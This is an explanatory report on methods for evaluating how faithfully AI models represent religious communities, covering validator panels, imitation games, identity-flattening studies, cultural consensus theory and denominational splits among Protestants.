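The researchers checked whether their questions represented Protestants in general by comparing them with two evangelical statements of faith. The expert who did the Protestant review pointed out a problem the rest of the team had missed, which was that mainline Protestants, who belong to older and often more liberal denominations, wouldn't accept those statements as representative. A reviewer who notices that a group has been left out may be more useful than one who only corrects doctrine.

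### Four universities and a church

CEFE-AI's validators come mainly from its member universities: Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The idea for the project came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, according to the host of Sinai and Synapses' podcast. The study of how seldom models mention religion has sixteen authors. Ten work at Brigham Young, one works at Yeshiva, and none represents a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist institution.

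Baylor University has named its core experts, who are the university chaplain and five academics in fields that include ethics, English and theology. A larger group of faculty advised on particular points. This arrangement gives the consortium many insider scholars but few ordinary adherents or former members. The consortium's survey of Americans doesn't make up for this, because its respondents didn't check any descriptions of religions.

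In the test that counted mentions of religion, the partners contributed to the questions, and nobody had to check the replies for accuracy. Wingate and colleagues asked the partners for everyday problems on which their faith had something to offer. The Jewish contributions included dress codes at work and the choice of a spouse.

The CEFE-AI consortium has tested accuracy for one religion. In its slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum, it showed results on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine. The models' scores didn't rise steadily over time, and some newer versions did much worse than the ones they replaced. The consortium also asked other faiths to help write questions of their own. A Latter-day Saint university is a natural place to write such a test, though historians and former members would probably add questions the university would miss or leave out.

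That problem could grow as the project expands. The consortium is asking religious leaders what AI should get right about their traditions and which misconceptions it should correct, according to Deseret News, a newspaper owned by the Latter-day Saint church. Leaders will readily point out false beliefs that make their religion look odd, such as the idea that kosher food has been blessed, but they have less reason to supply true statements that embarrass it. The consortium could also ask former members and outside historians for questions, and label each question with the kind of person who wrote it.

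The people who make these benchmarks also know each other. CEFE-AI partly funded FaithfulBench, whose researchers thank Wingate for his comments. One of them, DZ Kalman, interviewed Wingate for the podcast. This isn't improper in a new field, but it leaves few informed outsiders who could check the work.

### Who counts as a Christian

Before recruiting a panel of Christians, a tester has to decide who counts as Christian. Latter-day Saints worship Jesus as the Son of God and their saviour, and in a 2012 Pew Research Center poll, 97% of them said their religion was Christian. But they reject the doctrine of the Trinity, which holds that Father, Son and Holy Spirit are one God in three persons sharing a single being. They believe the three are separate beings united in purpose. The Vatican ruled in 2001 that Latter-day Saint baptism is invalid, although it accepts the baptisms of most Protestant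 churches.

Suppose a tester recruits 100 people who describe themselves as Christians, and ten of them are Latter-day Saints or Jehovah's Witnesses, who reject the Trinity. She shows them the sentence "Christians believe God is a Trinity" and requires 95% approval. Only the 90 Trinitarians approve it, so it gets 90% and fails. Then a colleague argues that the other ten aren't really Christians and removes them. The same sentence now passes with 100%.

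The colleague excluded people for rejecting the Trinity, then asked the rest whether Christians believe in it, so they were bound to say yes. The tester could still report the result as "Trinitarian Christians believe God is a Trinity", but that is true by definition.

Recruitment can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If the original panel had included only four non-Trinitarians among the 100, the sentence would have passed with 96%. A tester should therefore recruit by self-description, record each validator's branch, and publish the result with and without any group whose membership is in dispute. She could also change the sentence to "Most Christians believe God is a Trinity, but Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses, who consider themselves Christians, do not," which both groups can accept.

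The AI Christian Benchmark defines its score thresholds by creeds and similar documents. A score of 65 or above means a reply broadly reflects the Christianity of the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement that the Son is "of one substance" with the Father. A score of 80 or above means it reflects The Gospel Coalition's own founding documents and the historic Protestant confessions.

The standard for a score of 65 excludes Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and Unitarians. It is also a problem for Oneness Pentecostals, who believe that Jesus is God but deny that God is three persons. Catholics and Orthodox Christians accept the Nicene Creed, so a reply in line with their teaching could pass 65. But a Catholic answer to "What is the gospel?" would probably give the sacraments a role that the Protestant confessions deny them, so it would be unlikely to reach 80. An accurate description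 of the beliefs of the world's largest Christian church could therefore get a middling score.

In 2025, The Gospel Coalition gave seven AI platforms average scores between 40 and 64, with DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity at the top. Yet its scholars described both as broadly consistent with the Nicene Creed, with few qualifications. This may be partly because some of the seven questions cover topics the creed doesn't, such as whether the Bible is historically reliable. A score of 64 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model misstated the creed.

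An evangelical organisation is entitled to use an evangelical standard, and this one states its standard openly. The problem is the word "Christian" in the benchmark's title, because a developer who tuned a model to score well could end up teaching it that Catholics are less Christian than Presbyterians.

### Ahmadis and the law in Pakistan

Ahmadis raise the same problem for Islam, with much higher stakes. They consider themselves Muslims and follow Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, who founded their movement in Punjab in 1889. Most Ahmadis believe he was a prophet who was subordinate to Muhammad and brought no new law. Other Muslims generally hold that no prophet of any kind came after Muhammad, and many conclude that Ahmadis are outside Islam.

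A tester could handle this the same way as the Trinity. "Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet" is too simple, because Ahmadis also honour him as the "Seal of the Prophets" but interpret the title differently. A better answer is that Sunni and Shia Muslims believe no prophet came after Muhammad, most Ahmadis believe Ghulam Ahmad was a lesser prophet, and the two sides disagree about whether Ahmadis are Muslims. Sunni validators could check the first part and Ahmadis the second, and neither group would have to accept the other's view of who is a Muslim.

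In Pakistan, however, the law limits who can join a panel of Muslims. A constitutional amendment in 1974 declared Ahmadis to be non-Muslims, and since 1984 an Ahmadi who calls himself a Muslim has faced up to three years in prison. Citizens who want a passport that identifies them as Muslim have to sign a declaration that the Ahmadi founder, Ghulam Ahmad, was an impostor. If a tester in Lahore asked for Muslim volunteers, an Ahmadi could not safely come forward. Everyone on the panel might then agree that no prophet came after Muhammad, partly because the law had kept away people who would have disagreed.

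## Testing whether a description could pass as an insider's

Validators usually know that an outsider wrote the description they are judging, which may make them lenient or defensive. In an imitation test, they instead read answers from a real member of their group and from an imitator, without knowing which is which, and try to pick out the member. If they can't, the imitator has at least learned to talk like a member. Sociologists have run such tests on people for about twenty years, and researchers have recently begun to run them with AI models as the imitators.

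### The Imitation Game

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, developed the Imitation Game to study what they call interactional expertise, which is fluency in how a community talks about its practices, gained without taking part in them. A criminologist who has spent years talking to burglars may be able to discuss burglary as they do without ever having committed one. Collins and Evans contrast this with contributory expertise, which people acquire by taking part. A chatbot can't fast or take Communion, so it could have interactional expertise at most, and it would have to learn from text rather than from spending time with believers.

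The game has three players. The judge belongs to the group and asks the questions. Another member answers honestly, and an outsider answers as if he were a member. The judge then decides which of them is the outsider, rates her confidence from 1 to 4 and gives her reasons. Because she chooses the questions, no researcher has to decide beforehand what matters to Catholics.

Researchers summarise the guesses as an identification ratio:

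identification ratio = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses, including undecided ones

Suppose that of 100 judges, 55 guess correctly, 35 guess wrongly and 10 are undecided. The ratio is (55 − 35) ÷ 100 = 0.20. A ratio of 1 means every judge spotted the imitator. A ratio of 0 means the judges did no better than chance at telling the imitator from the member, and a negative ratio means they were wrong more often than right.

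The same ratio can describe very different results. If 20 judges guess correctly, none guess wrongly and 80 are undecided, the ratio is again 0.20, although the imitator has fooled nobody. A tester should therefore publish all three counts. She should also say how she decided which judges were undecided, because researchers usually put low-confidence judges in that group even if they guessed right.

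### Active Christians in seven countries

In *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2021) reported on games about Christianity in seven European countries. They expected non-religious people to imitate Christians more easily in Italy and Poland, where religion is part of everyday life, than in more secular countries.

The researchers made twelve visits between 2011 and 2013. Each time, students who identified as active Christians wrote questions and answered them. A larger group of non-Christian students then answered the same questions while pretending to be Christians, and new Christian judges compared their answers with the real ones. In total, 2,306 students pretended in this second stage and 547 judged. The table shows the pass rate, which is 1 minus the identification ratio, so a ratio of 0.20 becomes 80%.

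| City | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo, Italy | 99% | None |
| Wrocław, Poland | 93% | None |
| Budapest, Hungary | 84% | 59% |
| Cardiff, UK | 74% | 61% |
| Helsinki, Finland | 65% | 64% |
| Trondheim, Norway | 57% | 38% |
| Rotterdam, Netherlands | 24% | 17% |

In Palermo, Catholic judges could hardly tell non-religious students from practising Catholics. This is good evidence that people can talk convincingly about a faith they don't share. However, the students answered questions from only six of the original games, and those questions may have been easy.

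The Rotterdam result surprised the researchers. They suggested that secular students would seldom have heard how the Christian students talk, because many of the Christians came from nearby orthodox Protestant communities with their own schools, newspaper and political party. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the numbers. If it is right, an AI model would probably also be worse at imitating a group that keeps to itself than one that publishes a lot online.

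The scores were not very stable. The score in Budapest fell by 25 points in a year. Christians in Pécs, another Hungarian city, judged the same answers and gave similar results, so the Budapest judges were probably not the cause. The researchers now treat the earlier score as an outlier. A tester who sees a gap of 10 points between two AI models should repeat the test before ranking them.

### The ideological Turing test

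In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test for political opinions, the "ideological Turing test." He named it after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said in an interview that liberals could explain conservatives' views but conservatives could not explain liberals'. Caplan, a libertarian, wanted to test this claim. He offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians.

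Caplan thought that people who can state an opposing view as well as its supporters do are likely to be more objective and wiser. He admitted that the criterion was imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views. Krugman did not take up Caplan's challenge.

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried the test by writing liberal arguments on a law blog. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He pointed out in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), on The Volokh Conspiracy, that they already knew he was a libertarian. Validators who know that a chatbot wrote an answer might be just as suspicious.

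### Atheists and Christians imitate each other

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran Caplan's test on religion in 2011. Fifteen contestants each answered one set of questions as an atheist and another as a Christian. For most of them, one set of answers was honest and the other was an imitation. Readers rated each entry as atheist, leaning atheist, leaning Christian or Christian.

Libresco published the results on the religion website Patheos in *Who Won the Atheist Round?* and *Christian Round Winners*. The table gives the average share of judges who thought an entry came from a real member of their group, with the lowest and highest shares in brackets. It leaves out one contestant who identified as both atheist and Christian.

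| Round | Judges | Real members | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 1,133 atheists | 56% (36–71%) | 62% (25–94%) |
| Christian | 93 Christians | 59% (30–76%) | 49% (23–78%) |

Atheists found the Christians' imitations slightly more convincing, on average, than the answers of real atheists. The three most convincing "atheists" were all Christians. Libresco persuaded 78% of the Christian judges that she was a Christian, more than any real Christian did. She may not have been a typical atheist, since she announced her conversion to Catholicism a year later, according to Christianity Today.

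One real Christian, Jeannine, convinced only 30% of the Christian judges, yet 61% of the atheist judges believed she was an atheist. If a chatbot had written her honest answers, a tester using this method would have concluded that it didn't understand Christianity.

These results also show why a tester needs to know how often judges recognise real members. An AI model that convinced 56% of the atheists would have matched the average real atheist, even though 56% seems mediocre on its own.

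In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco blamed both her questions, which she thought were boring and easy to guess, and the clues the judges relied on. One Catholic did well because many atheists assumed that no Christian would enjoy a certain webcomic. Caplan, who also voted, wrote in another Econlib post (2011) that he had taken references to obscure atheist authors as a strong sign of a real atheist. Libresco wrote stranger questions for the second year. The answers became more varied, and some atheists accused each other of being fakes.

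In *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), Libresco reported that Catholics posing as atheists wrote the two entries that most atheists rated "very likely atheist". All five real atheists ranked below them.

### Comparing AI models with human imitators

A tester can also compare answers without asking anyone to guess. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected answers from members of a group, from outsiders imitating them, and from AI models told to speak as members. They measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

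The study involved 3,200 people and 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability, none of them religious. The researchers used nine questions, including "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" and others on political topics such as immigration. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models, and gathered 100 answers from each source for each identity.

The researchers measured similarity in six ways. Two measures compared the words in the answers, two compared their meaning, and two compared where the answers fell on a five-point scale, such as how hard they made life sound for the group. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about what life is like. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the insiders' in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired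 vision and 16 for non-binary people.

The two questions on politics gave 48 comparisons for each group. The models were closer to the outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, and 15 for White people. The researchers found no such effect when they asked whether a message was offensive or asked for a more positive rewording.

For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to imagine blindness might well think of that, but a blind person would probably talk about immigration itself.

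The models' answers also varied less than people's did. In 100 answers, the two GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When models answered as non-binary people, their responses often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate outsiders because outsiders write much of the online text that names a group. This could be a serious problem for Jehovah's Witnesses and Scientologists, since outsiders have written so much about them. It may matter less for Catholics, who have also written a great deal as Catholics.

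The researchers tried two remedies. Giving a model a name common among Black Americans, instead of telling it to speak as a Black person, often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Making the models' output more random did not make their answers as varied as people's before GPT-4 started producing nonsense.

All four models date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models behave. The design would still work for religion. A tester could ask Muslims about Ramadan, ask non-Muslims to answer as Muslims, and see which group's answers are closer to a new model's.

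### A chatbot passes as a Finn

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the Imitation Game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 as the imitator. They expected the model to fail because models learn from much less Finnish text than English, and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In an earlier study, even people of Somali descent who had grown up in Finland struggled to pass as majority Finns.

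Each of 36 judges questioned a person and the chatbot, then tried to decide which was human. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the identification ratio was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. The chatbot passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. But with so few judges, the margin of error runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so a larger study might find that Finns can tell the difference more often than not.

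The judges often looked for slang and relaxed grammar, which misled them. In the 58 rounds where they relied on language, the ratio was −0.35. They did better, at 0.14, when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes. Segersven had found a similar weakness in a 2025 test with rock climbers. The model's answers got the facts and slang of climbing right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. A Muslim judge might therefore learn more by asking what the last hour of a fast feels like than by asking when the fast ends.

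The Finnish judges were looking for a human, which is different from looking for a member of a religion. A chatbot could describe Ramadan as a Muslim would and still fail because its prose was too tidy. Human imitators help separate the two problems. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used them in *Who are you?* when testing whether an AI system could imitate one of the researchers based on ten years of that person's messages.

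Friends and colleagues of a researcher tried to identify the researcher in a chat. In 7 of 10 rounds they picked an AI system over a friend who was imitating the researcher, and in 13 of 20 they picked the real researcher over the AI system. Neither result differs reliably from chance, but a larger test of this kind could show whether a model imitates Catholics better than a well-informed Protestant does.

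### An archive of 960 answers

The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* contains AI imitations of religious believers that people outside the project could test. ZeMKI (2026), a research centre at the University of Bremen, announced it in July. Its six Christian and six Muslim personas include ordinary believers, historical figures, and representatives of a school of scholarship or a movement.

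The researchers asked each of the 12 personas to outline its view of other religions. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude model, each through both its public chat website and its developer interface. They collected ten answers for each combination of persona, model and access method, for a total of 960 answers, or 80 per persona.

Kamal and colleagues, who documented the archive in a working paper, wanted the models to commit to a theological position instead of giving a balanced survey. They kept the persona descriptions short so that the theology would come from the models.

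The archive doesn't include answers from real believers, so it can't yet show whether the imitations are any good. A tester could put the same question to lay Muslims and to non-Muslims pretending to be Muslims, mix their answers with the archive's, and ask Muslim judges to pick out the real ones. For the historical figures, scholars would have to compare the answers with what those people wrote.

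The ten repeated answers could also show whether the models flatten believers, as Wang and colleagues found with other groups. If ten real Muslims disagree about other religions far more than a model's ten answers do, the model is giving one version of Islam. A tester could check whether the six Christian personas differ as much as they should. The question about other religions suits these checks because chatbots tend to be polite about all faiths, and a strict believer who sounded equally warm about every religion would be suspicious.

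Comparing the websites with the developer interfaces would be harder because the researchers asked for answers of about 500 tokens (fragments of words) on the websites but set no length on the interfaces. They collected everything in August and September 2025, so judging current models would require adding new answers to the archive.

### Why passing isn't fidelity

An imitator can pass as an insider by using a group's most familiar mannerisms. *Artificial Intelligence's Understanding of Religion* (2024) includes a prayer that Claude 2, a model from 2023, wrote for a father whose son had cancer. The model assumed the family was Irish Catholic and mentioned the saints and the "emerald light of faith". When the user explained that they were Orthodox Jews, the model kept most of the prayer, removed Jesus and the saints, and added "Hashem", a Hebrew name for God. Many readers would accept the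 result as Jewish, but an Orthodox Jew might notice that it leaves out the name of the son's mother, which Jews customarily include when they pray for someone who is ill.

Real members can do badly on the test if their views are unusual. A reader of Libresco's essay recalled a liberal Christian whose honest answers did badly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. The reader also worried that real Christians would write what they thought a typical Christian would say, so imitators would only have to match a stereotype. Libresco replied that she had told contestants to be honest. The reader suggested collecting members' answers without telling them about the contest, which a tester could easily do if she asked their permission before using the answers.

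The result also depends on the judges. In Libresco's first Christian round, a real Christian called Kat convinced 76% of the Christians but only 47% of the atheists who judged the same entries. Libresco explained in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) that only votes from the group in question decided the winners.

Even members may not know enough about each other to judge whether a description could pass as an insider's. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank real and AI-written replies by how likely a particular volunteer was to have written them. Seven of the volunteer's friends ranked the real replies first most often, while five strangers with only a short profile ranked some of the AI replies above the real ones. A Catholic from Chicago may know as little about Catholic life in Kerala as those strangers knew about the volunteer, so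 the choice of judges matters as much in this test as it does for approving descriptions.

Sounding like a member is also a different skill from describing the group. "Catholics believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ" accurately states doctrine, but few Catholics would describe their own faith that way, and a judge might take the speaker for an outsider. A chatbot playing an American Catholic could say that the bread and wine are symbols and that the Church teaches this. It would be wrong about the Church's teaching, but Pew found in its survey that many American Catholics make the same mistake, so many Catholic judges would accept the answer.

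Personal details are also poor evidence that a writer is an insider. The reader who wrote to Libresco had correctly picked out one real Christian because the entry included the words "when I was in seminary", which seemed too bold for an atheist to invent. But a chatbot playing a priest would readily invent that kind of detail.

Believers can miss mistakes even when they care about accuracy. *God says we are right!* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Muslims said they distrusted AI on religious questions and preferred answers from scholars. When they didn't know who had written the answers, they preferred the AI's and failed to notice serious faults in them. A tester who uses an imitation test should therefore also have someone check the answers against texts and other evidence. She should keep the judges' written reasons too, because a developer can learn what to correct from "He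 left out his mother's name" but not from an identification ratio of 0.20.

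## Measuring how far a community agrees

A tester who writes a single reference answer for Muslims or Protestants assumes that the members of that group agree. She should check this before writing the answer. If they disagree, a chatbot that correctly describes a minority's belief will lose marks, and the score won't show that the error was in her reference answer.

A tester can't learn why people disagree by counting votes on each question separately. Suppose 70% of a panel of Christians answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. The 30% may not know much about their religion, or they may belong to a branch that teaches the opposite. To tell which, the tester has to look at many questions together and see whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority in the same way.

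### Recovering an answer key from people's answers

Anthropologists faced this problem before AI testers did. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious gets conflicting replies, and she knows neither the local answers nor which villagers are best informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) offered a mathematical way to estimate both, now called cultural consensus theory. It assumes that people who know an answer will agree with each other and people who guess will agree only by luck, so someone whose answers often match other people's probably knows a lot.

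The theory assumes that everyone on the panel shares one answer key and that they answer separately, so that they agree because of the key and not because they copied each other. It also assumes that the questions are equally hard, so that each person's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that uneven difficulty did little harm, but a religious panel can easily break the assumption of a shared key.

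Take two people, i and j, who have answered the same questions. Let L be the number of possible answers to each question, and M the share of questions on which the two gave the same answer. Dᵢ is the probability that person i knows an answer without guessing, and Dⱼ is the same for person j. Both know the answer with probability Dᵢ × Dⱼ, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. Together these cases give M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L, which rearranges to:

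(L × M − 1) ÷ (L − 1) = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

The left side is the pair's agreement after correcting for matches due to chance. For example, two students in the 1986 paper gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, so M is 0.85 and L is 2. Their corrected agreement is (2 × 0.85 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1), or 0.70.

Romney and colleagues call D a person's cultural competence. It can't be calculated from one pair of people, because the equation has two unknowns, but three people are enough. Suppose the three pairs in a group have corrected agreements of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 (invented numbers). Only competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fit all three. A larger panel gives more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit them best.

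The last step is to work out the answer key by weighting each person's answers according to their competence, D. For yes-or-no questions, the weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D) ÷ (1 − D). A person with a competence of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.9 and a person with 0.5 gets 1.1, so one well-informed person can outvote two poorly informed ones.

To test the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a general-knowledge quiz whose answers the researchers already knew. The competences they calculated without using those answers correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that an actor called Burton played Spartacus. Most students thought this was true, but Kirk Douglas played the role.

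A method that infers the answer from agreement can't detect a mistake that most people share. About half of the Catholics in CARA's survey were wrong about their Church's teaching on Communion, and a panel of people like them could put that mistake into the answer key.

The method appeals to testers because it works with small panels. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 would usually be enough to settle 95% of a set of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. This holds only if all nine share one answer key.

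### Checking that there is only one key

If everyone shares an answer key, differences in competence should explain nearly all of the pattern in who agrees with whom. Researchers check this with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying factor explains. Romney and colleagues wanted the first eigenvalue to be several times the second, and everyone's competence to be positive. "Several times" later became a rule of thumb, which *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) gives as a ratio above 3.

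The 1986 paper applied the check to interviews from a town in Guatemala, where people had sorted 27 diseases in two ways. When they sorted them as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so the townspeople clearly shared beliefs about contagion. When they sorted them by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that the town had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had described such beliefs as part of Latin American culture.

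Checking how far a panel agrees can stop a researcher from writing a single answer key for a community that doesn't share one set of answers. The check is less reliable when the panel includes members of two branches that agree about most things.

### Seven Catholics and three Baptists

Suppose a tester asks seven Catholics and three Baptists 20 yes-or-no questions about Christianity, and everyone answers as their own church teaches. They all agree on 14 questions, such as whether Jesus rose from the dead. On the other six, the Catholics say yes and the Baptists say no:

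- Should babies be baptised?
- Do the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ?
- Is there a purgatory?
- Was Mary free from sin all her life?
- Does the pope have authority over all Christians?
- Should Christians ask saints in heaven to pray for them?

Two Catholics match on every question, as do two Baptists, so the corrected agreement for each pair is 1. A Catholic and a Baptist match on 14 of 20 questions, or 0.7, which the formula corrects to 0.4. The tester puts these numbers in a ten-by-ten grid, with 1 on the diagonal because each person agrees perfectly with herself. The two largest eigenvalues are 7.7 and 2.3. Their ratio is 3.4, so by the rule of thumb the panel has one culture.

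The Catholics score 0.98 for competence and the Baptists 0.58. Nobody has a negative score, so the panel passes that check too. The three Baptists answered every question as their church teaches, but by this measure they appear to know little more than half of their own religion.

On each of the six disputed questions, the seven Catholics have a combined weight of about 32 and the three Baptists about 4, so the Catholic answer goes into the key every time. A simple majority vote would have had the same result, but the formula also gives odds of about a trillion to one in favor of "yes" as the Christian answer to "Is there a purgatory?"

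The original fitting method would not have helped. Romney and colleagues left out the diagonal of the grid, which holds each person's agreement with herself, and estimated it from the other entries. For this panel, their method raises the ratio to about 4.6 and lowers the Baptists' competence to 0.52.

Whether the rule detects the split depends heavily on who is on the panel and which questions the tester asks. The table shows the same calculation, with 1 on the diagonal, for four panels of ten people answering 20 questions.

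| Panel | Disputed questions | Two largest eigenvalues | Ratio | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Catholics, 3 Baptists | 6 | 7.7 and 2.3 | 3.4 | One culture |
| 7 Catholics, 3 Baptists | 7 | 7.4 and 2.6 | 2.9 | Not one culture |
| 8 Catholics, 2 Baptists | 9 | 8.0 and 2.0 | 4.1 | One culture |
| 5 Catholics, 5 Baptists | 6 | 7.0 and 3.0 | 2.3 | Not one culture |

Two Baptists on a panel of ten could oppose the Catholics on nearly half the questions, and the panel would still pass the ratio test. A tester who wants to find disagreements should therefore recruit equal numbers from each branch she knows of, even if one branch is much larger in the population. She can use population figures later to support a statement such as "most Christians believe".

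The requirement that nobody has a negative value can reveal some divided groups. Mueller and Veinott analysed how US senators voted on 19 issues that mattered to trade unions in 2005 and 2006. More than half of the senators had negative values because the parties had opposed each other on most of the votes, even though the first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, which on its own would suggest overwhelming consensus. Branches of a religion usually share too many beliefs to produce negative values.

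In *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) proposed another check, measuring how much better the answer key predicts people's answers than guessing would. This is easier to interpret than a ratio of eigenvalues, but an overall figure can hide the same split. In the example, the Catholic key correctly predicts 182 of the panel's 200 answers, while guessing would get about 100 right. On the six disputed questions, the key predicts all 42 of the Catholics' answers and none of the Baptists' 18. The tester would see the problem only if she broke the figure down by branch.

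### Models that allow several keys

Breaking the results down by branch works if the tester already knows which branches matter. If she doesn't, later models can sort people into groups by their answers and estimate a separate answer key for each group.

Mueller and Veinott fit their model with one group, then two, then three, and so on. Adding groups always fits the answers better, so they subtract a penalty for each extra group and choose the number with the best result. For the senators, the best number was four. Without using party labels, the model produced a group of 30 Democrats, two groups of Republicans with 39 and 15 members, and a mixed group of 14 Democrats, one independent and one Republican.

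They also applied their model to the Guatemalan interviews about hot and cold remedies, in which Romney and colleagues had found no coherent beliefs. The model found two groups of people, who largely agreed about the remedies for 13 diseases, including arthritis and malaria. For the other 14, including measles and diabetes, one group tended to think that contagious diseases needed hot remedies and the other that they needed cold ones. A method that allowed only one answer key couldn't detect this pattern. Romney and colleagues had looked for a second culture in 1986 by analysing only the 12 people with positive values, but had still found no consensus.

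Other researchers extended consensus theory to allow for several cultures. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) describe a model for answers on a sliding scale, and credit Anders and Batchelder with a 2012 version for true-or-false questions. In these models, the agreement between two people depends on how well each knows their own culture's answer key and how similar the two keys are. The Catholics and the Baptists would then all have full competence, and the 0.4 would measure the similarity between Catholic and Baptist beliefs.

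The researcher has to set the number of cultures in the 2014 model. Anders and colleagues suggest counting the large eigenvalues before the drop-off, then checking whether answers simulated from the model have the same pattern as the real ones. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extends the approach to rating scales, which would suit questions such as "How important is confession to being Catholic?"

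Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, let the data determine the number of cultures. They accept that there may be multiple "ground truths" when groups hold incompatible views. Their model can also predict a group's answer to a question nobody was asked, by comparing it with similar questions. They tested it on subjects such as leadership, food and humour. Using such predictions as reference answers about religion would be risky because similar questions can have opposite answers. Baptists, for example, say yes to "Should believers be baptised?" and no to "Should babies be baptised?"

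A group that one of these models finds isn't necessarily a branch of a religion. In Guatemala, the two groups differed in age and number of children, so younger and older people may have learned different things. The 2014 model also assigns each person to exactly one culture, which doesn't suit a woman who grew up Baptist, married a Catholic and takes something from both. The tester should show each group's answers to some of its members and ask them what the group has in common.

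### AI models as informants

AI models can also answer the questions, but they may make a community look more united than it is. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and values. They had ten AI models answer as people from each of ten countries, using six prompts, which gave 60 sets of AI answers per country. They then worked out one answer key from the people's answers and another from the AI models' answers, and compared the two.

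On religious values, the keys matched on every question in the five ethnically diverse countries and on 80% of questions in the other five. But in both sets, the first factor explained more of the variation among the AI models than among people, by about 17 percentage points on average. The models usually gave the majority's answer but left out much of the disagreement. Pothugunta and Lalor call this "consensus inflation".

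They warn that a high competence score means only that an AI model is close to the majority, and should not count as better knowledge of the culture. Their formula for competence also ignores minus signs, so a person who consistently opposed the majority could score as highly as one who consistently agreed with it. The warning sign that revealed the split among the senators would then disappear.

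The method has other weaknesses when applied to religion. The researchers computed a single key for each country, including Malaysia, where nearly two thirds of people are Muslim and most of the rest are Buddhist, Christian or Hindu. The 60 sets of AI answers came from only ten models, several of them from the same companies. Some of their agreement may come from shared training, which would violate the method's assumption that informants answer independently. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones might do better. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that several AI answers are as informative as answers from several people.

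### FaithfulBench and the Protestants

Kadous and colleagues learned how much Protestants disagree when they tried to treat them as one group in FaithfulBench, which scores AI advice to religious users. Their first set of 100 Protestant scenarios covered six families of denominations and came with a single guide to giving Protestant advice. On a scale from −1 to +1, AI models given the guide averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios but only +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and they stopped using the set.

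The Methodist scenarios may also have been harder. The researchers could have checked by writing a Methodist guide and seeing whether the score rose. Either way, a single average for Protestants would have hidden a gap of nearly half a point.

They then measured the disagreement directly. They wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and had an AI model answer each one seven times, each time using only the texts that one tradition treats as authoritative.

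| Tradition | Texts |
|---|---|
| Lutheran | Book of Concord |
| Reformed | Westminster Standards, Three Forms of Unity |
| Anglican | Thirty-Nine Articles |
| Baptist | Baptist Faith and Message |
| Methodist | Articles of Religion, Wesley's Standard Sermons |
| Pentecostal | Classical statements of fundamental truths |
| Anabaptist | Schleitheim, Dordrecht and 1995 Mennonite confessions |

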